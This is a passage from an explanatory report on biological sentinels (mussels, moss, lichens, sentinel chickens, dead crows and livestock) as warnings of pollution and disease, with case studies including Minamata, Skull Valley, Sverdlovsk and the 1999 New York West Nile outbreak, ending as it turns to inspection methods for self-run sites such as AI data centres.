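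Which species is most sensitive depends on the chemical. The manufacturer of the algae monitor states that algae are more sensitive than *Daphnia* or fish to herbicides, some heavy metals and several other pollutants. A utility that kept both algae and *Daphnia* would be less likely to miss a pollutant than one that kept twice as many *Daphnia*.

### From the laboratory to the river

Measurements of sensitivity can vary widely even under controlled conditions. Foguth and colleagues list two estimates of the concentration of PFOS that kills half of a group of roundworms in 48 hours, and one is more than 1,000 times the other. They suggest that the worms' ages or the form of the chemical might have differed. A utility that relied on one published estimate could set its alarm threshold far too high or too low.

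River water also differs chemically from the water used in laboratory tests. Laboratories usually test one chemical at a time, often at concentrations that animals rarely meet in nature. Abdullahi and colleagues note that each chemical in a mixture can be at one-hundredth of its legal limit and still contribute to the mixture's toxicity. An animal in the river responds to the whole mixture, so it may trigger an alarm even when tests for each chemical are normal. But other features of the water can make the animal less responsive. Copper, for example, is less toxic to *Daphnia* in hard water than in soft water.

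Laboratory tests also deliver the poison directly to a healthy animal while someone watches, so they leave out failures that can occur at a utility. Suppose an alarm triggered by five closed mussels detects the pollutant 94% of the time under these conditions. At the utility, the contaminated water might reach the tank in 80% of incidents, the equipment might be working 90% of the time, and staff might act on 70% of alarms. If these probabilities are independent, the channel leads to action in about 47% of incidents (0.94 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). More sensitive mussels could raise that figure to 50% at most, while staff who acted on every alarm would raise it to 68%.

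## Sentinel and bioindicator networks in the field

Toxicologists in a laboratory know which poison an animal received and how much, but in the field researchers have to establish that the animals and the people were exposed to the same hazard, and then compare what happened to each. They have seldom done this for chemical hazards.

Rabinowitz, Gordon and colleagues (2005), in *Animals as Sentinels of Human Environmental Health Hazards*, searched the medical database MEDLINE for studies from 1966 to 2002 in which animals might have warned of a danger to people. They found 1,236 and drew 100 at random, half on chemical or physical hazards and half on infections. A vet and a physician then checked each study for three links to human health.

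| What the study documented | Chemical hazards | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| People shared the animals' exposure | 8% | 68% |
| Animals and people differ in susceptibility | 4% | 18% |
| Effects on people's health | 0% | 62% |

Part of this gap comes from the search for chemical hazards, which excluded studies of humans to keep out irrelevant papers. That makes the zero in the last row less surprising. The sample is also small, and finding none in 50 is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%.

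Even so, the missing links limit what an overseer can conclude from a sick animal. If nobody has shown that people shared the exposure, the animal's illness may have nothing to do with them. If nobody has compared susceptibilities, the animal might fall ill long before or long after people do. Without data on people's health, nobody can calculate the animals' sensitivity (how often they fell ill when people were harmed) or false-alarm rate (how often they fell ill when people were not), which the utility's board needed to interpret the chemist's calls.

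Infections are easier to link between animals and people because a blood test can identify the same virus in a dog and its owner, whereas stunted growth in a fish has many possible causes. The chemical studies' designs also made causes hard to establish. Many compared animals in a polluted place with animals from a cleaner one, but the two populations may differ genetically, for example because one has evolved tolerance. A survey of living animals also misses those the pollution has already killed. Only one of the 50 chemical studies followed groups of animals over time.

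### What later reviews added

A second review, *Animals as sentinels of chemical terrorism agents* (Rabinowitz, Wiley and colleagues, 2008), looked for evidence that animals could warn of a chemical weapons attack because they were more susceptible than people, reacted sooner or were more likely to be exposed. It found limited evidence for a few agents, some of it anecdotal, and concluded that this did not justify routinely using animals as sentinels for airborne chemical weapons. That conclusion reflects missing data and does not show that animals would fail to react. The review still recommended that poison centres include calls about animals in their surveillance, which costs little.

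The evidence on infections has grown, but much of it concerns past exposure. Bowser and Anderson (2018), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease*, reviewed 142 studies, of which 108 tested dogs' blood for antibodies to estimate how common an infection was. These tests show that a dog was infected at some point, which helps to map a disease but may be little help in predicting when people will fall ill. In one study that did measure timing, researchers in Houston tested young stray dogs every week and found West Nile virus six weeks before the city's first human case. In Zimbabwe, researchers found that infection rates in dogs and people rose together in some places but not in others, and advised against using the dogs to predict human disease. Bowser and Anderson did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review shows what researchers have tried more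 than how well it works.

Testing a drug in only one species can also mislead regulators about its effects on others. Coecke and Hartung (2026), in *Towards the One Exposome*, describe how vets in South Asia gave cattle diclofenac, a painkiller that is safe for mammals at the doses used. Vultures that ate the carcasses died of kidney failure, and more than 95% of the region's *Gyps* vultures disappeared within a decade. Dogs and rats multiplied on the uneaten carcasses, and by one estimate, rabies and other infections then caused about 100,000 extra human deaths a year. The vulture deaths would have been poor evidence of whether the drug poisoned people, but they were a sign of another danger to people, the spread of infection. Coecke and Hartung call for joint surveillance of wildlife, livestock and people, though their paper is a conceptual review and does not test such a system.

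### Rats and workers on the same plantations

*Parallel assessment of male reproductive function in workers and wild rats* (Multigner, Kadhel and colleagues, 2008) made the comparison that the chemical studies in the 2005 review lacked. The study, conducted in Guadeloupe, examined 42 men who applied pesticides on banana plantations and 45 who did not use pesticides, as well as 21 adult male ship rats trapped on plantations and 20 trapped on an islet in a marine reserve.

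The plantation rats had 41% less testosterone in their blood than the islet rats. Their testes were no lighter, and were smaller relative to body weight only because the plantation rats, which ate bananas, were fatter.

The workers did not differ significantly from the other men on any measure of semen or hormones. Their average sperm concentration was about 20% lower, but it varied so much between men that the difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% range from 55% lower to 11% higher, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. Testosterone varied less, and the workers' average was 9% lower, with a range from about 21% lower to 3% higher, so the rats' testosterone was probably more affected than the men's.

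Multigner and colleagues conclude that wild rats seem more sensitive than people, but the rats may also have received a larger dose. A rat spends its whole life on the plantation, starting in the womb, whereas the men applied pesticides on about 30 days a year as adults. The men had worked long enough to have been exposed to older pesticides that the rats never encountered. Nobody measured the dose in either group. The islet differed from the plantations in food as well as pesticides, and only 17% of the men invited took part.

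An overseer who had seen only the rats would have raised an alarm about the workers' fertility. Checking whether that alarm was false takes a lot of work. The researchers had to set up a sperm laboratory and an animal autopsy laboratory, and they still had too few men to settle the question.

### Portland's moss survey

In Portland, Oregon, the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) had one permanent monitor for toxic metals in the air and up to two mobile ones. DEQ also had a computer model that estimated pollution from known emissions. The model predicted 0.33 nanograms of cadmium per cubic metre at the permanent monitor, but the monitor measured 2.6, almost eight times as much. Cadmium can cause cancer, and Oregon's benchmark for clean air is 0.6. Something in the city was emitting cadmium that the model left out, and DEQ lacked the resources to monitor every suspected source.

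Moss has no roots, so it absorbs water, nutrients and any metals from the air. Donovan, Jovan and colleagues (2016), in *Using an epiphytic moss to identify previously unknown sources of atmospheric cadmium*, divided Portland into squares one kilometre wide and picked a random point in each. In December 2013 they collected a common moss from the nearest suitable tree, and took extra samples close to some points to learn how quickly levels changed with distance. They collected the samples in six batches, each spread over the whole city, so that a rainy week could not make one district look clean. They measured the cadmium in 346 samples.

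The highest levels surrounded two makers of stained glass, which neither had nor needed a permit to emit cadmium. In a statistical model, distance from these two glassworks predicted the cadmium in the moss, and the region's 124 permitted sources added no significant information once the glassworks were included. DEQ had built its own model from the permits, so that model could not have identified a business without one.

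Other evidence suggests that the larger glassworks was a source. The moss around it also contained arsenic and selenium, which glassmakers use, and none of the other 133 businesses within 500 metres had a process likely to emit much of these metals. In October 2015 DEQ put an air monitor 120 metres away. Cadmium averaged 29.4 nanograms per cubic metre, 49 times the benchmark. After the company stopped using cadmium in February 2016, the average fell to 1.1. DEQ had chosen October because cadmium at its permanent monitor tended to peak then, so some of the fall could be seasonal, but a seasonal change is unlikely to explain a 27-fold drop.

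The moss survey cost $20,000, according to Maxfield's *How Science Revealed Portland's Air Quality Crisis* (2016), while a single DEQ air monitor cost about $150,000. The survey used borrowed laboratory space, and it did not replace a monitor, because moss cannot show how much cadmium people breathe. Donovan and colleagues had air readings from only four sites to compare with the moss. The two measures agreed closely, but four sites are too few to reliably convert moss levels into air levels. Oregon DEQ's *Moss Sampling Procedures Using Portland as a Study Area* (2018) describes moss as a way to choose where to put air monitors.

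Moss has an advantage over the American air monitors that ran on a published six-day schedule. It absorbs metals every day, for perhaps as long as a few years, so a factory could not look clean by cutting emissions on sampling days. The glassworks also had no reason to expect anyone to test the trees. This suggests that a record built up slowly in many places is hard to manipulate, although nobody has tested that against a polluter who knew about the survey.

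The moss did not give an early warning. The larger glassworks had been on its site since 1974. A timeline that Oregon DEQ (2016) sent to the governor also shows how long the evidence took to have an effect:

- December 2013: researchers collect the moss.
- May 2015: DEQ receives the cadmium results.
- June 2015: DEQ matches the worst areas to the glassworks.
- October 2015: air monitoring begins.
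- January 2016: DEQ receives the first air results from a laboratory.
- February 3, 2016: the public learns of the problem, and the larger glassworks stops using cadmium the next day.

Nearly nine of these 26 months passed after the regulator had the moss results. DEQ said it waited because nobody knew what a level in moss meant for the air. That was true, but planning quick air tests before the results came in could have saved months.

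The smaller glassworks shows that official instruments can produce the evidence without anyone drawing the conclusion. In 2009 the EPA ran a monitor at a school 278 metres from it and recorded an average of 7.29 nanograms of cadmium, about twelve times Oregon's benchmark. Portland Mercury's *The DEQ Nearly Pinpointed Glass Factory Pollution Years Ago* reports that regulators already suspected the glassworks and its neighbours. When the EPA monitored again in 2011, cadmium was still two to three times the benchmark, but the agency described it as well below levels of significant concern. OPB's *Portland's Toxic Air Problem* reports that DEQ later sent the moss researchers a list of glassmakers to compare with their map and left this glassworks off it.

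Volunteers and researchers have since used the method in Seattle's Duwamish Valley. The Duwamish River Community Coalition's *Moss Study Fact Sheet* reports that temporary air monitors found concentrations of metals in the places the moss had indicated. But the Puget Sound Clean Air Agency's *TREE Duwamish Valley Community Report* found that health risks from air pollution there were similar to those in the other areas it studied, and that diesel exhaust accounts for 85% of the potential cancer risk from the region's air. Both findings can be correct, because measuring metals in moss would not capture most of that risk.

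### Lichens and the changing air

Lichens, like moss, take what they need from the air, and many species die where levels of sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal, are high. In 1970 the British lichenologists David Hawksworth and Francis Rose published a scale for estimating those levels from the lichens on tree trunks. An observer listed the lichens on a trunk and matched them to one of eleven zones, each corresponding to a range of winter sulphur dioxide, from above 170 micrograms per cubic metre down to clean air. In the worst zones a trunk had only algae or a crust of one tolerant lichen, and in the best it had long, shrubby species. Anyone who could recognise the species could survey a county without equipment.

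The scale depended on the conditions in which Hawksworth and Rose had matched lichens to sulphur dioxide. The gas had been high for decades, and the lichens had had time to adjust to it. As Britain burned less coal, sulphur dioxide fell faster than lichens could spread, so a bare trunk might stand in air that had been fairly clean for years. In London during the 1980s, Hawksworth and Pauline McManus found that some species from the scale's cleaner zones returned before those from the zones in between, so the lichens on one trunk could match several zones at once.

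Nitrogen then became more important. Ammonia from farms and nitrogen oxides from traffic favour some lichens and harm others, and ammonia also makes bark less acidic. A trunk near a cattle farm may lack the clean-air species and be covered in a bright orange lichen that thrives on nitrogen. An observer using the 1970 scale could blame the missing species on sulphur dioxide that was no longer there. Lichenologists have since developed separate scales for nitrogen, which will also need checking if the mix of pollutants changes again.

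### Chickens, dead crows and West Nile virus

West Nile virus circulates between birds and mosquitoes, and infected mosquitoes sometimes pass it to people. Officials want to find it early so they can kill mosquitoes and warn residents. California agencies have used three kinds of evidence. They trap mosquitoes and test them for the virus. They keep small flocks of chickens outdoors and test their blood for antibodies every week or two. They also ask the public to report dead birds, especially crows, which often die of the infection, as they did in New York in 1999.

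Healy, Reisen and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the Efficiency and Cost of West Nile Virus Surveillance Methods*, compared mosquito traps, sentinel flocks and dead birds in parts of California from 2004 to 2012. Agencies usually had many more traps than flocks, which would have made the traps look better, so the researchers paired each flock with its nearest trap and counted only dead birds found nearby. They then identified 524 weeks in which at least one method detected the virus at a site.

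| Measure | Chicken flock | Mosquito trap | Dead birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly cost of one flock, trap or bird | $111 | $72 | $65 |
| Typical lead over chickens at the start of the season | – | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Virus weeks detected, April to June | 38% | 71% | 14% |
| Virus weeks detected, July and August | 62% | 49% | 11% |
| Virus weeks detected, September and October | 72% | 32% | 9% |

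Where dead birds were found, they gave the earliest warning, but they detected the virus in only about a tenth of the weeks when it was known to be present. Chickens detected it in the most weeks over the whole season but were the slowest, partly because an infected bird needs time to make antibodies. These percentages overstate every method's sensitivity, because the data omit weeks when all three missed the virus.

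The best choice depends on how an agency measures value. For each $1,000 spent, testing dead birds produced about three more positive results than either mosquito traps or chickens. An agency that went by this figure alone might give up its chickens and keep the traps and dead birds, but that combination detected 54% of the virus weeks, while traps and chickens detected 93%. Healy and colleagues recommend basing a system on dead birds and adding mosquitoes and chickens as money allows, provided that crows or similar species live in the area. Few such birds live in the Coachella Valley, where the agency tested only 79 dead birds in nine years.

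Agencies could also save money by using smaller flocks. Flocks of seven chickens detected the virus in 91% of the cases that full flocks detected, with almost no delay. Chickens in the same cage are exposed to much the same mosquitoes, so the eighth and ninth add little information.

People can fall ill before any of these methods gives a warning. California added West Nile virus to its surveillance programme in 2000, but the state's first detection, in 2002, was a human case, according to *West Nile Virus State of the Art Report of MALWEST Project*. *West Nile virus surveillance using sentinel birds* reports on eleven years of testing crows and related birds in northern Italy. Researchers evaluated 99 seasons and found the virus in birds or patients in 79 of them. It appeared in birds in 73 seasons and in patients in 60. In six seasons, patients had the virus but none of the tested birds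 did.

Officials in Lombardy, Italy, have also used sentinels to decide when to test donated blood for West Nile virus, starting only after the virus turned up in animals or mosquitoes. *Assessment of the Costs Related to West Nile Virus Monitoring in Lombardy* reports that this saved more than 40% of the monitoring plan's costs over five years, and that mosquito testing gave an average lead of about a month. The saving depends on that lead, since blood donated before the first detection would go untested.

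### Fewer crows and fewer callers

Dead birds have become less useful as an early warning of West Nile virus in California. *Epidemic versus endemic West Nile virus dead bird surveillance in California* (Foss, Feiszli and colleagues, 2023) compares the early years of the epidemic with recent ones. In 2005, the virus was found first in dead birds in 27 of the 34 counties where at least two methods found it. In 2020, it was found first in dead birds in only 7 of 22 counties, and in mosquitoes in 12. The average date of the first infected dead bird moved four weeks later, while the date for mosquitoes stayed the same. Chickens were the first to show infection in no county in 2005 and in one in 2020.

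Reports of dead birds fell by 91%, from 223,855 in 2004–2006 to 19,859 in 2018–2020. One reason is that there are fewer birds. In annual counts from 2004 to 2019, California's crows declined by about 5% a year, enough to roughly halve the population, and yellow-billed magpies declined by about 8% a year, enough to reduce theirs by nearly three quarters.

But reports of dead crows fell by 93%, much more than the crow population did. Raven numbers grew by almost 4% a year, and reports of dead ravens still fell by 86%, so most of the decline in reports must have causes other than a fall in bird numbers. Less virus was circulating, and the share of tested crows that were infected fell from 50% to 29%. Foss and colleagues also point to less news coverage and less public interest. The number of agencies collecting the birds fell from 82 of 92 in 2005 to 53 of 88 in 2020.

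The number of calls about dead crows always depended on where people live. Some of the highest rates of human infection are in thinly populated counties, where there are few people to find the birds. A county may therefore have no reports because it has no virus, no crows, or nobody looking for them.

Some of the loss was reversible. Agencies used to reject any bird dead for more than a day, until they learned they could still detect the virus in older carcasses. When Solano County began to accept birds dead for up to two days, the number sent for testing rose from 12 to 28, and the old rule would have excluded 12 of the 28. Reports also tend to rise after a publicity campaign.

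### Five kinds of field failure

The failures in these networks fall into five kinds that need different remedies. This grouping is an inference from the cases and does not come from any of the studies.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The hazard is present but the sentinel shows no sign of it | Chickens in Los Angeles, 2003 |
| Late alarm | The sign comes too late to prevent much harm | Counts of dead birds |
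| False alarm | The sign appears without the danger to people | Infected birds in winter |
| Drift | The same sign comes to mean something different | Lichens |
| Loss | The sentinels, or the people who report on them, disappear | Crows and callers in California |

When a sentinel network misses a threat, people usually find out only through another channel. *West Nile Virus in California* reports that in 2003 none of the sentinel chickens in urban Los Angeles developed antibodies, although infected crows and mosquitoes were found near them. Officials relying on the chickens alone would have concluded that the virus had not reached the city.

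The same animals can give an early or a late alarm, depending on how officials use them. *Optimal Sampling Strategies for Detecting Zoonotic Disease Epidemics* warns that counts of dead birds may reveal only the later stages of a severe epidemic, because many birds must die before the count stands out. The five-week lead in California came from laboratory tests, in which one infected bird is enough to raise the alarm. Testing costs more than counting and works only for a virus that officials already know to look for.

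A correct measurement can still cause a false alarm. Birds found dead in California in winter sometimes carry West Nile virus from an old infection, when mosquitoes are spreading little or none of it. Foss and colleagues left such cases out of their comparison. Similarly, in 2024 Michael Tisza and colleagues found genetic material from H5N1 avian influenza in wastewater from ten Texas cities, but this did not show that people were infected, because sewers can also carry discarded milk and animal waste.

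It can also be impossible to tell whether an alarm was false. A preliminary analysis published by the State of Oregon listed four places in Portland where moss suggested the greatest exposure to metals, one of them near a Precision Castparts metal components factory. The Oregon Health Authority's *Metals in air near Precision Castparts not likely to harm health* (2018) reported that air tests there in 2016 and 2017 found metal levels unlikely to harm health. The moss dated from 2013 to 2015, and nobody had tested the air in those years. Either the danger had been lower than the moss suggested or the air had since improved, and the state could not tell which.

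Drift is harder to notice than a false alarm because the sentinel keeps responding and the observers keep following the rules. The observers can detect drift by occasionally comparing the sentinel with an instrument, as lichenologists could with sulphur dioxide monitors. A utility that kept mussels at its intake would need to make such a comparison whenever the river's normal chemistry changed.

When no reports arrive, the water may be clean, the sentinels may have missed a problem, or the sentinels may have been lost. A loss is easier to check for than a miss, because overseers can count living sentinels as well as dead ones. California had an annual bird survey that showed the crows declining, and it knew how many calls it received. For the utility, the county's health office could record how many calls of any kind its complaints line receives each month. If residents stopped calling about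 low pressure and cloudy water as well as strange smells, the more likely explanation would be that they had given up on the line.

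## Cases in which animals contradicted the official account

Researchers and agencies set up the moss surveys and chicken flocks to look for a hazard. In four well-known cases without such a network, animals fell ill in ways that did not fit what a company or government was telling the public. In three of them, the party under suspicion also held much of the evidence. In the fourth, New York in 1999, officials made an honest mistake.

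### Minamata, 1953–1968

In the 1950s, people in fishing villages around Minamata, in southern Japan, began to lose control of their limbs and speech. Seventeen of the first 52 known patients died. The chemical company Chisso was discharging factory waste into the bay. The factory used mercury to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient for plastics, and the process also produced methylmercury, a nerve poison that accumulates in fish. Chisso denied that its waste was the cause. According to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, Japan's trade ministry defended the company in 1959, arguing that no similar patients lived near other factories of the same kind and that Chisso used inorganic mercury while the suspected poison was organic.

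Chisso controlled the information that scientists could have used to test this defence. One of its researchers had shown in 1951 that making acetaldehyde produces organic mercury. But when scientists from Kumamoto University asked in 1957 what organic compounds the factory made, Chisso mentioned only vinyl chloride, so they looked for the source in the wrong process. The scientists also relied on the factory's engineers for an analysis of the waste water, which listed copper, lead, arsenic and manganese but not mercury. Later the company gave them a fake sample.

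Chisso did not control the animals around Minamata Bay. From around 1950, fishermen saw fish swimming wildly at the surface and seabirds that could no longer fly. Around 1953, cats that ate fish from the bay began to stagger, convulse and run in circles. In August 1954, a local newspaper reported that mice were multiplying in one village because its cats had died. A few people were already ill by then, but doctors did not report the human disease to the health authorities until May 1956.

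*A Central Nervous System Disease of Unknown Cause*, a field study from the 1950s that appeared in English in 2020, compared 40 households with patients to 68 neighbouring households without. Kitamura, Miyata and colleagues found that 50 of the 61 cats in the patients' households had died, against 24 of 60 in the others. The cats generally died one or two months before a person in the same household did. Between them, the two groups also kept about 400 chickens but reported only two recent chicken deaths. This pattern was consistent with a poison in fish.

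The figures came from interviews, and families with a sick member may have remembered their cats' deaths better than other families did. The cats could also have been spreading an infection. Kitamura and colleagues thought this unlikely because the disease did not spread outward from a starting point, and because the gap between cases in one household ranged from six days to well over a year.

In 1958 Chisso moved its outlet from the bay to a nearby river, which unintentionally provided a further test of whether its waste was the cause. Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, objected that new patients near the river would prove it was. Fish and cats then began to die around other coastal villages, and from 1959 people there fell ill too.

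Hosokawa had also been feeding cats waste from the acetaldehyde process. In October 1959, after 78 days, cat number 400 developed the disease. Chisso kept the result secret and halted the experiments until the following year. Two outsiders photographed a note of the results in 1962, and Hosokawa testified about them from his hospital bed in 1970.

By then the government had already conceded. In 1965 the disease appeared in Niigata, near a factory owned by Japan's second-largest acetaldehyde producer, which refuted the argument that only Chisso's neighbours were ill. A lawsuit over the Niigata cases went to trial in 1967. In September 1968 the government accepted that waste from both factories had caused the disease, almost twelve years after the university's scientists first pointed to contaminated fish and Chisso's waste.

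### Skull Valley, 1968

On March 14, 1968, sheep began to die in Skull Valley, Utah, about 30 miles from Dugway Proving Ground, where the US Army tested chemical and biological weapons. Army staff said they had run no recent hazardous tests and were "definitely not responsible", according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024).

The Army held the records of what it had released. The day before the deaths began, a jet had sprayed the nerve agent VX over a target area about 27 miles west of the valley. The denial lasted a week. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) reports that Senator Frank Moss of Utah then released a Pentagon document confirming the test. Axios describes the Pentagon's own release of the information as inadvertent.

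About 6,400 sheep died within a week, and ranchers had to slaughter another 600 that could no longer move or eat. Sick animals seemed dazed, tilted their heads and walked stiffly, as scientists would expect from VX, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The sheep were probably more exposed than people because they ate contaminated grass and snow. Military experts reported no sign of nerve-agent illness among residents. Deseret News' *Nerve gas likely caused lifelong ills* (1994) questions this, citing Army records of several residents who had what they thought was bad flu that week. Scientists told the newspaper that their symptoms could have come from mild poisoning.

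Much of the later evidence came from the Army's own laboratory. *Army* (Woolf, 1998), an article in The Salt Lake Tribune, reported that a 1970 study found VX in snow and grass from the area and called the evidence "incontrovertible". In 1972 the laboratory fed sheep grass contaminated with VX and saw the same symptoms as in the Skull Valley sheep. Common insecticides, which the military had suggested as an explanation, produced different symptoms.

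The 1970 study remained confidential until 1978, and apparently nobody outside the military reported on it until Woolf did. The Army paid the ranchers about $1 million but never accepted responsibility. Dugway's commander told Woolf that the test "may have" contributed to the deaths, but that nobody had identified the precise chain of causes. The residue, the symptoms and the feeding experiment together leave little reason to prefer another explanation, although the 1970 study had difficulty calculating the dose and concluded only that there could have been enough VX to kill the sheep.

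### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock, killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat from sick animals south of the city. American agencies suspected that a military microbiology facility had accidentally released anthrax spores into the air.

Local medical officials told Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the researchers therefore pieced together the cases from a list used to compensate families, household interviews, gravestones and notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies. They could work out where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military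 facility to the southern edge of the city.

Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line. In Abramovo, the most distant at 50 kilometres from the facility, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered. According to airport records, the wind blew along this line for most of April 2, but in fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after April 2.

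Officials said the livestock that died were the source of the bad meat, so the deaths alone did not contradict their account. The location and timing of the deaths were harder to explain. People carry meat along roads to markets and kitchens, so there is no obvious reason for it to cause illness in a straight line downwind. If meat was the source, animals would also have had to fall ill before people did, but the earliest livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis occurred on April 5, a day after the first recorded human case. A possible exception is a sheep that, according to another document, was slaughtered on March 28, but the researchers found no diagnosis for it.

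The sheep cases also extended the line beyond the places where people fell ill. Residents of Abramovo reported no human cases. In the researchers' model of the plume, the dose there was less than a tenth of the dose at a city factory where 18 of the patients had worked, which suggests that sheep are more susceptible than people.

According to the National Security Archive, Meselson at first doubted the early American intelligence, which came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors. After Soviet physicians presented their case in the United States in 1988, he and several colleagues thought the meat explanation plausible but wanted more evidence. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause, though a senior Russian disarmament official later expressed doubt. Meselson's team first visited the city that June.

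Fifteen years after the outbreak, the map of cases, the wind records and autopsies showing that victims had inhaled the spores provided evidence of an airborne release, but they could not show what had gone wrong inside the facility. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former official of the Soviet weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

### New York, 1999

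On September 3, 1999, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that St Louis encephalitis, a brain infection spread by mosquitoes, was making people ill in New York City. The diagnosis relied on antibody tests that can also react to related viruses. GAO's *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how officials found that the diagnosis was wrong.

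Separate agencies handled people, wildlife and zoo animals, though no one was withholding the evidence. The state's public health laboratory could not test birds. Two federal animal laboratories could, but lacked the materials to identify West Nile virus. The CDC's laboratory had those materials, but one of its section chiefs told the Bronx Zoo's pathologist to send her samples elsewhere. The city official in charge of communicable diseases did not learn until September 22 that the state's wildlife pathologist had been finding encephalitis in dead birds.

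A vet in Queens had been treating crows with nervous disorders since about mid-June, and the wildlife pathologist examined about 400 dead birds in August. Birds then died at the Bronx Zoo. St Louis encephalitis, the diagnosis in people, was not known to kill birds, so either the birds had a different disease or the diagnosis was wrong. The CDC assumed the birds had a different disease, and on September 10 one of its ecologists told city staff that the two outbreaks were probably a coincidence. That would have been reasonable if the diagnosis in people had been certain.

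By September 15 both animal laboratories had isolated a virus from the birds, and their tests for St Louis encephalitis were negative. One of them sent its virus to the CDC, which found on September 23 that it resembled West Nile virus, never before seen in the Americas. New tests on patients' samples and genetic work by a researcher in California supported this finding. On September 27 the CDC announced the corrected diagnosis, 24 days after the first one.

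The CDC objected that GAO gave the animals too much credit, because tests on human samples were revealing the mistake at the same time. The state laboratory had repeatedly failed to find genetic material from the St Louis virus in patients. GAO acknowledged this work but still considered the animal evidence critical to the timing of the correction. The human tests might well have corrected the diagnosis without the birds, though perhaps later.

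### Why the evidence was hard to remove

Chisso could hide the result from cat 400 because it controlled the experiment and the notes, but dozens of families had watched cats die in the fishing villages, and it could not hide those deaths. In Sverdlovsk, the KGB could confiscate hospital records, but the sheep in Abramovo had belonged to different households, and more than a decade later Meselson and colleagues interviewed the owners of six of the sheep.

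The Soviet authorities also had less reason to hide the livestock deaths, because their account depended on those deaths. Some of the veterinary documents came from P. N. Burgasov, a former deputy health minister who had co-written a version of that account. He is unlikely to have known that the villages' locations would later be evidence against it.

Physical remains can also outlast an attempt at secrecy. In *Reappraisal of the Historic 1959 Cat Experiment in Minamata*, Eto, Yasutake and colleagues (2001) examined tissue from another of Chisso's cats, number 717, which had turned up in a university storage area. They found high mercury levels and the brain damage typical of methylmercury poisoning. Such evidence can still be disputed. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a later team thought its analysis of the same cat's brain could change how the poisoning is understood, while critics called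 the results overstated.

Someone also has to keep the remains and be willing to report on them. A Skull Valley resident told Deseret News that officials from Dugway landed in his yard in a helicopter and collected dead wildlife. The Army could not prevent ranchers from seeing their sheep die, so their observations were independent of it. But the Army stored and interpreted some of the samples that explained the deaths, and the public did not learn the results for decades.

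Officials also explained deaths away when the animals had many owners or died across a wide area. They attributed the sheep deaths in Utah to insecticide and the bird deaths in New York to coincidence. In both cases, other evidence was needed to rule out these explanations.

### Warning and response

The animals' illness, the official acceptance of its cause and the action to protect people did not always come in that order.

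| Case | First sign in animals | Main protective step | Officials accept the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minamata | About 1950 (fish and seabirds) | Acetaldehyde production ends, by May 1968 | September 1968 |
| Skull Valley | March 14, 1968 | Ban on open-air tests, 1969 | Army still denied responsibility in 1998 |
| Sverdlovsk | April 5, 1979 (first documented diagnosis) | Antibiotics and vaccination, April 1979 | Yeltsin's reported statement, May 1992 |
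| New York | Mid-June 1999 | Mosquito control, September 3, 1999 | September 27, 1999 |

New York began spraying under the wrong diagnosis, but the spraying still helped because mosquitoes spread both the suspected virus and the actual one. The correct diagnosis mainly added a warning about mosquitoes that bite during the day. In Sverdlovsk, medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible, while the government maintained that meat was the cause. Some of the effort went into burning uninspected meat, which could not protect anyone from airborne spores.

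In Skull Valley, everyone could see that the sheep were sick, but the response depended on a fact that only the Army had. Ranchers said they lost the chance to treat the animals because of Dugway's denials.

The government had enough evidence to act at Minamata but did not. Japan's food safety law allowed a prefecture to ban the sale of poisonous food, and Shizuoka Prefecture had used it in 1950 against shellfish containing an unidentified poison. In 1957 Kumamoto Prefecture asked the national health ministry whether it could do the same at Minamata. The ministry advised people not to eat fish from the affected part of the bay, but said a ban was impossible without clear evidence that all the fish there were poisonous. The government did not regulate the factory's waste even after a university researcher extracted methylmercury from its sludge in 1962. The factory stopped producing acetaldehyde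 because the company no longer needed it.

Chisso paid half of Minamata's local taxes and was important to Japan's export industry. A lawyer later asked the official behind the 1957 advice why he had gone beyond the law to import polio vaccine but had not used the law at Minamata. He replied that "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak", according to the European Environment Agency. Better evidence from the cats would probably not have overcome Chisso's influence. A utility board could likewise fail to act on a clear warning if closing the intake were expensive.

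### False alarms that nobody remembers

These four cases are famous because the animals' deaths turned out to matter, so they cannot show how often an unexplained die-off signals a danger to people. The National Research Council's *Animals as Sentinels* lists poisons first identified in animals, and describes cattle that died in a dense fog at an English show in 1873, before later air pollution harmed people. Such a list is evidence that animals can give a warning. But it leaves out die-offs unrelated to human health and correct warnings that nobody followed up, so it cannot be used to estimate sensitivity or a false-alarm rate.

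Even in the famous cases, most individual animal deaths were weak evidence. At Minamata, two in five cats in households without patients died, and cats in households with patients were only about twice as likely to die. Some of the cats in households without patients had probably eaten the same fish, so their deaths would have been a sign of danger in the bay but a poor guide to which families were ill. In New York State, local health departments reported as many as 17,000 dead birds in 1999, and laboratories confirmed West Nile virus in 130. Most of the birds never reached a laboratory, so the number infected was probably higher. But in August, the state's wildlife pathologist was still finding several apparently unrelated causes of death, and someone who had dismissed the first dead crows would usually have been right to do so.

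## Inspection methods for sites the inspected party runs

At Minamata, scientists relied on Chisso's own engineers to analyse the factory's waste water. Nuclear inspectors also work inside sites run by the party they are checking. Election auditors check results from machines whose software they cannot fully examine. Both groups have developed ways to get evidence that the inspected party or the software cannot alter unnoticed. Researchers are now adapting some of these methods to the data centres where companies train and run AI models.

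### Accounts, seals and cameras

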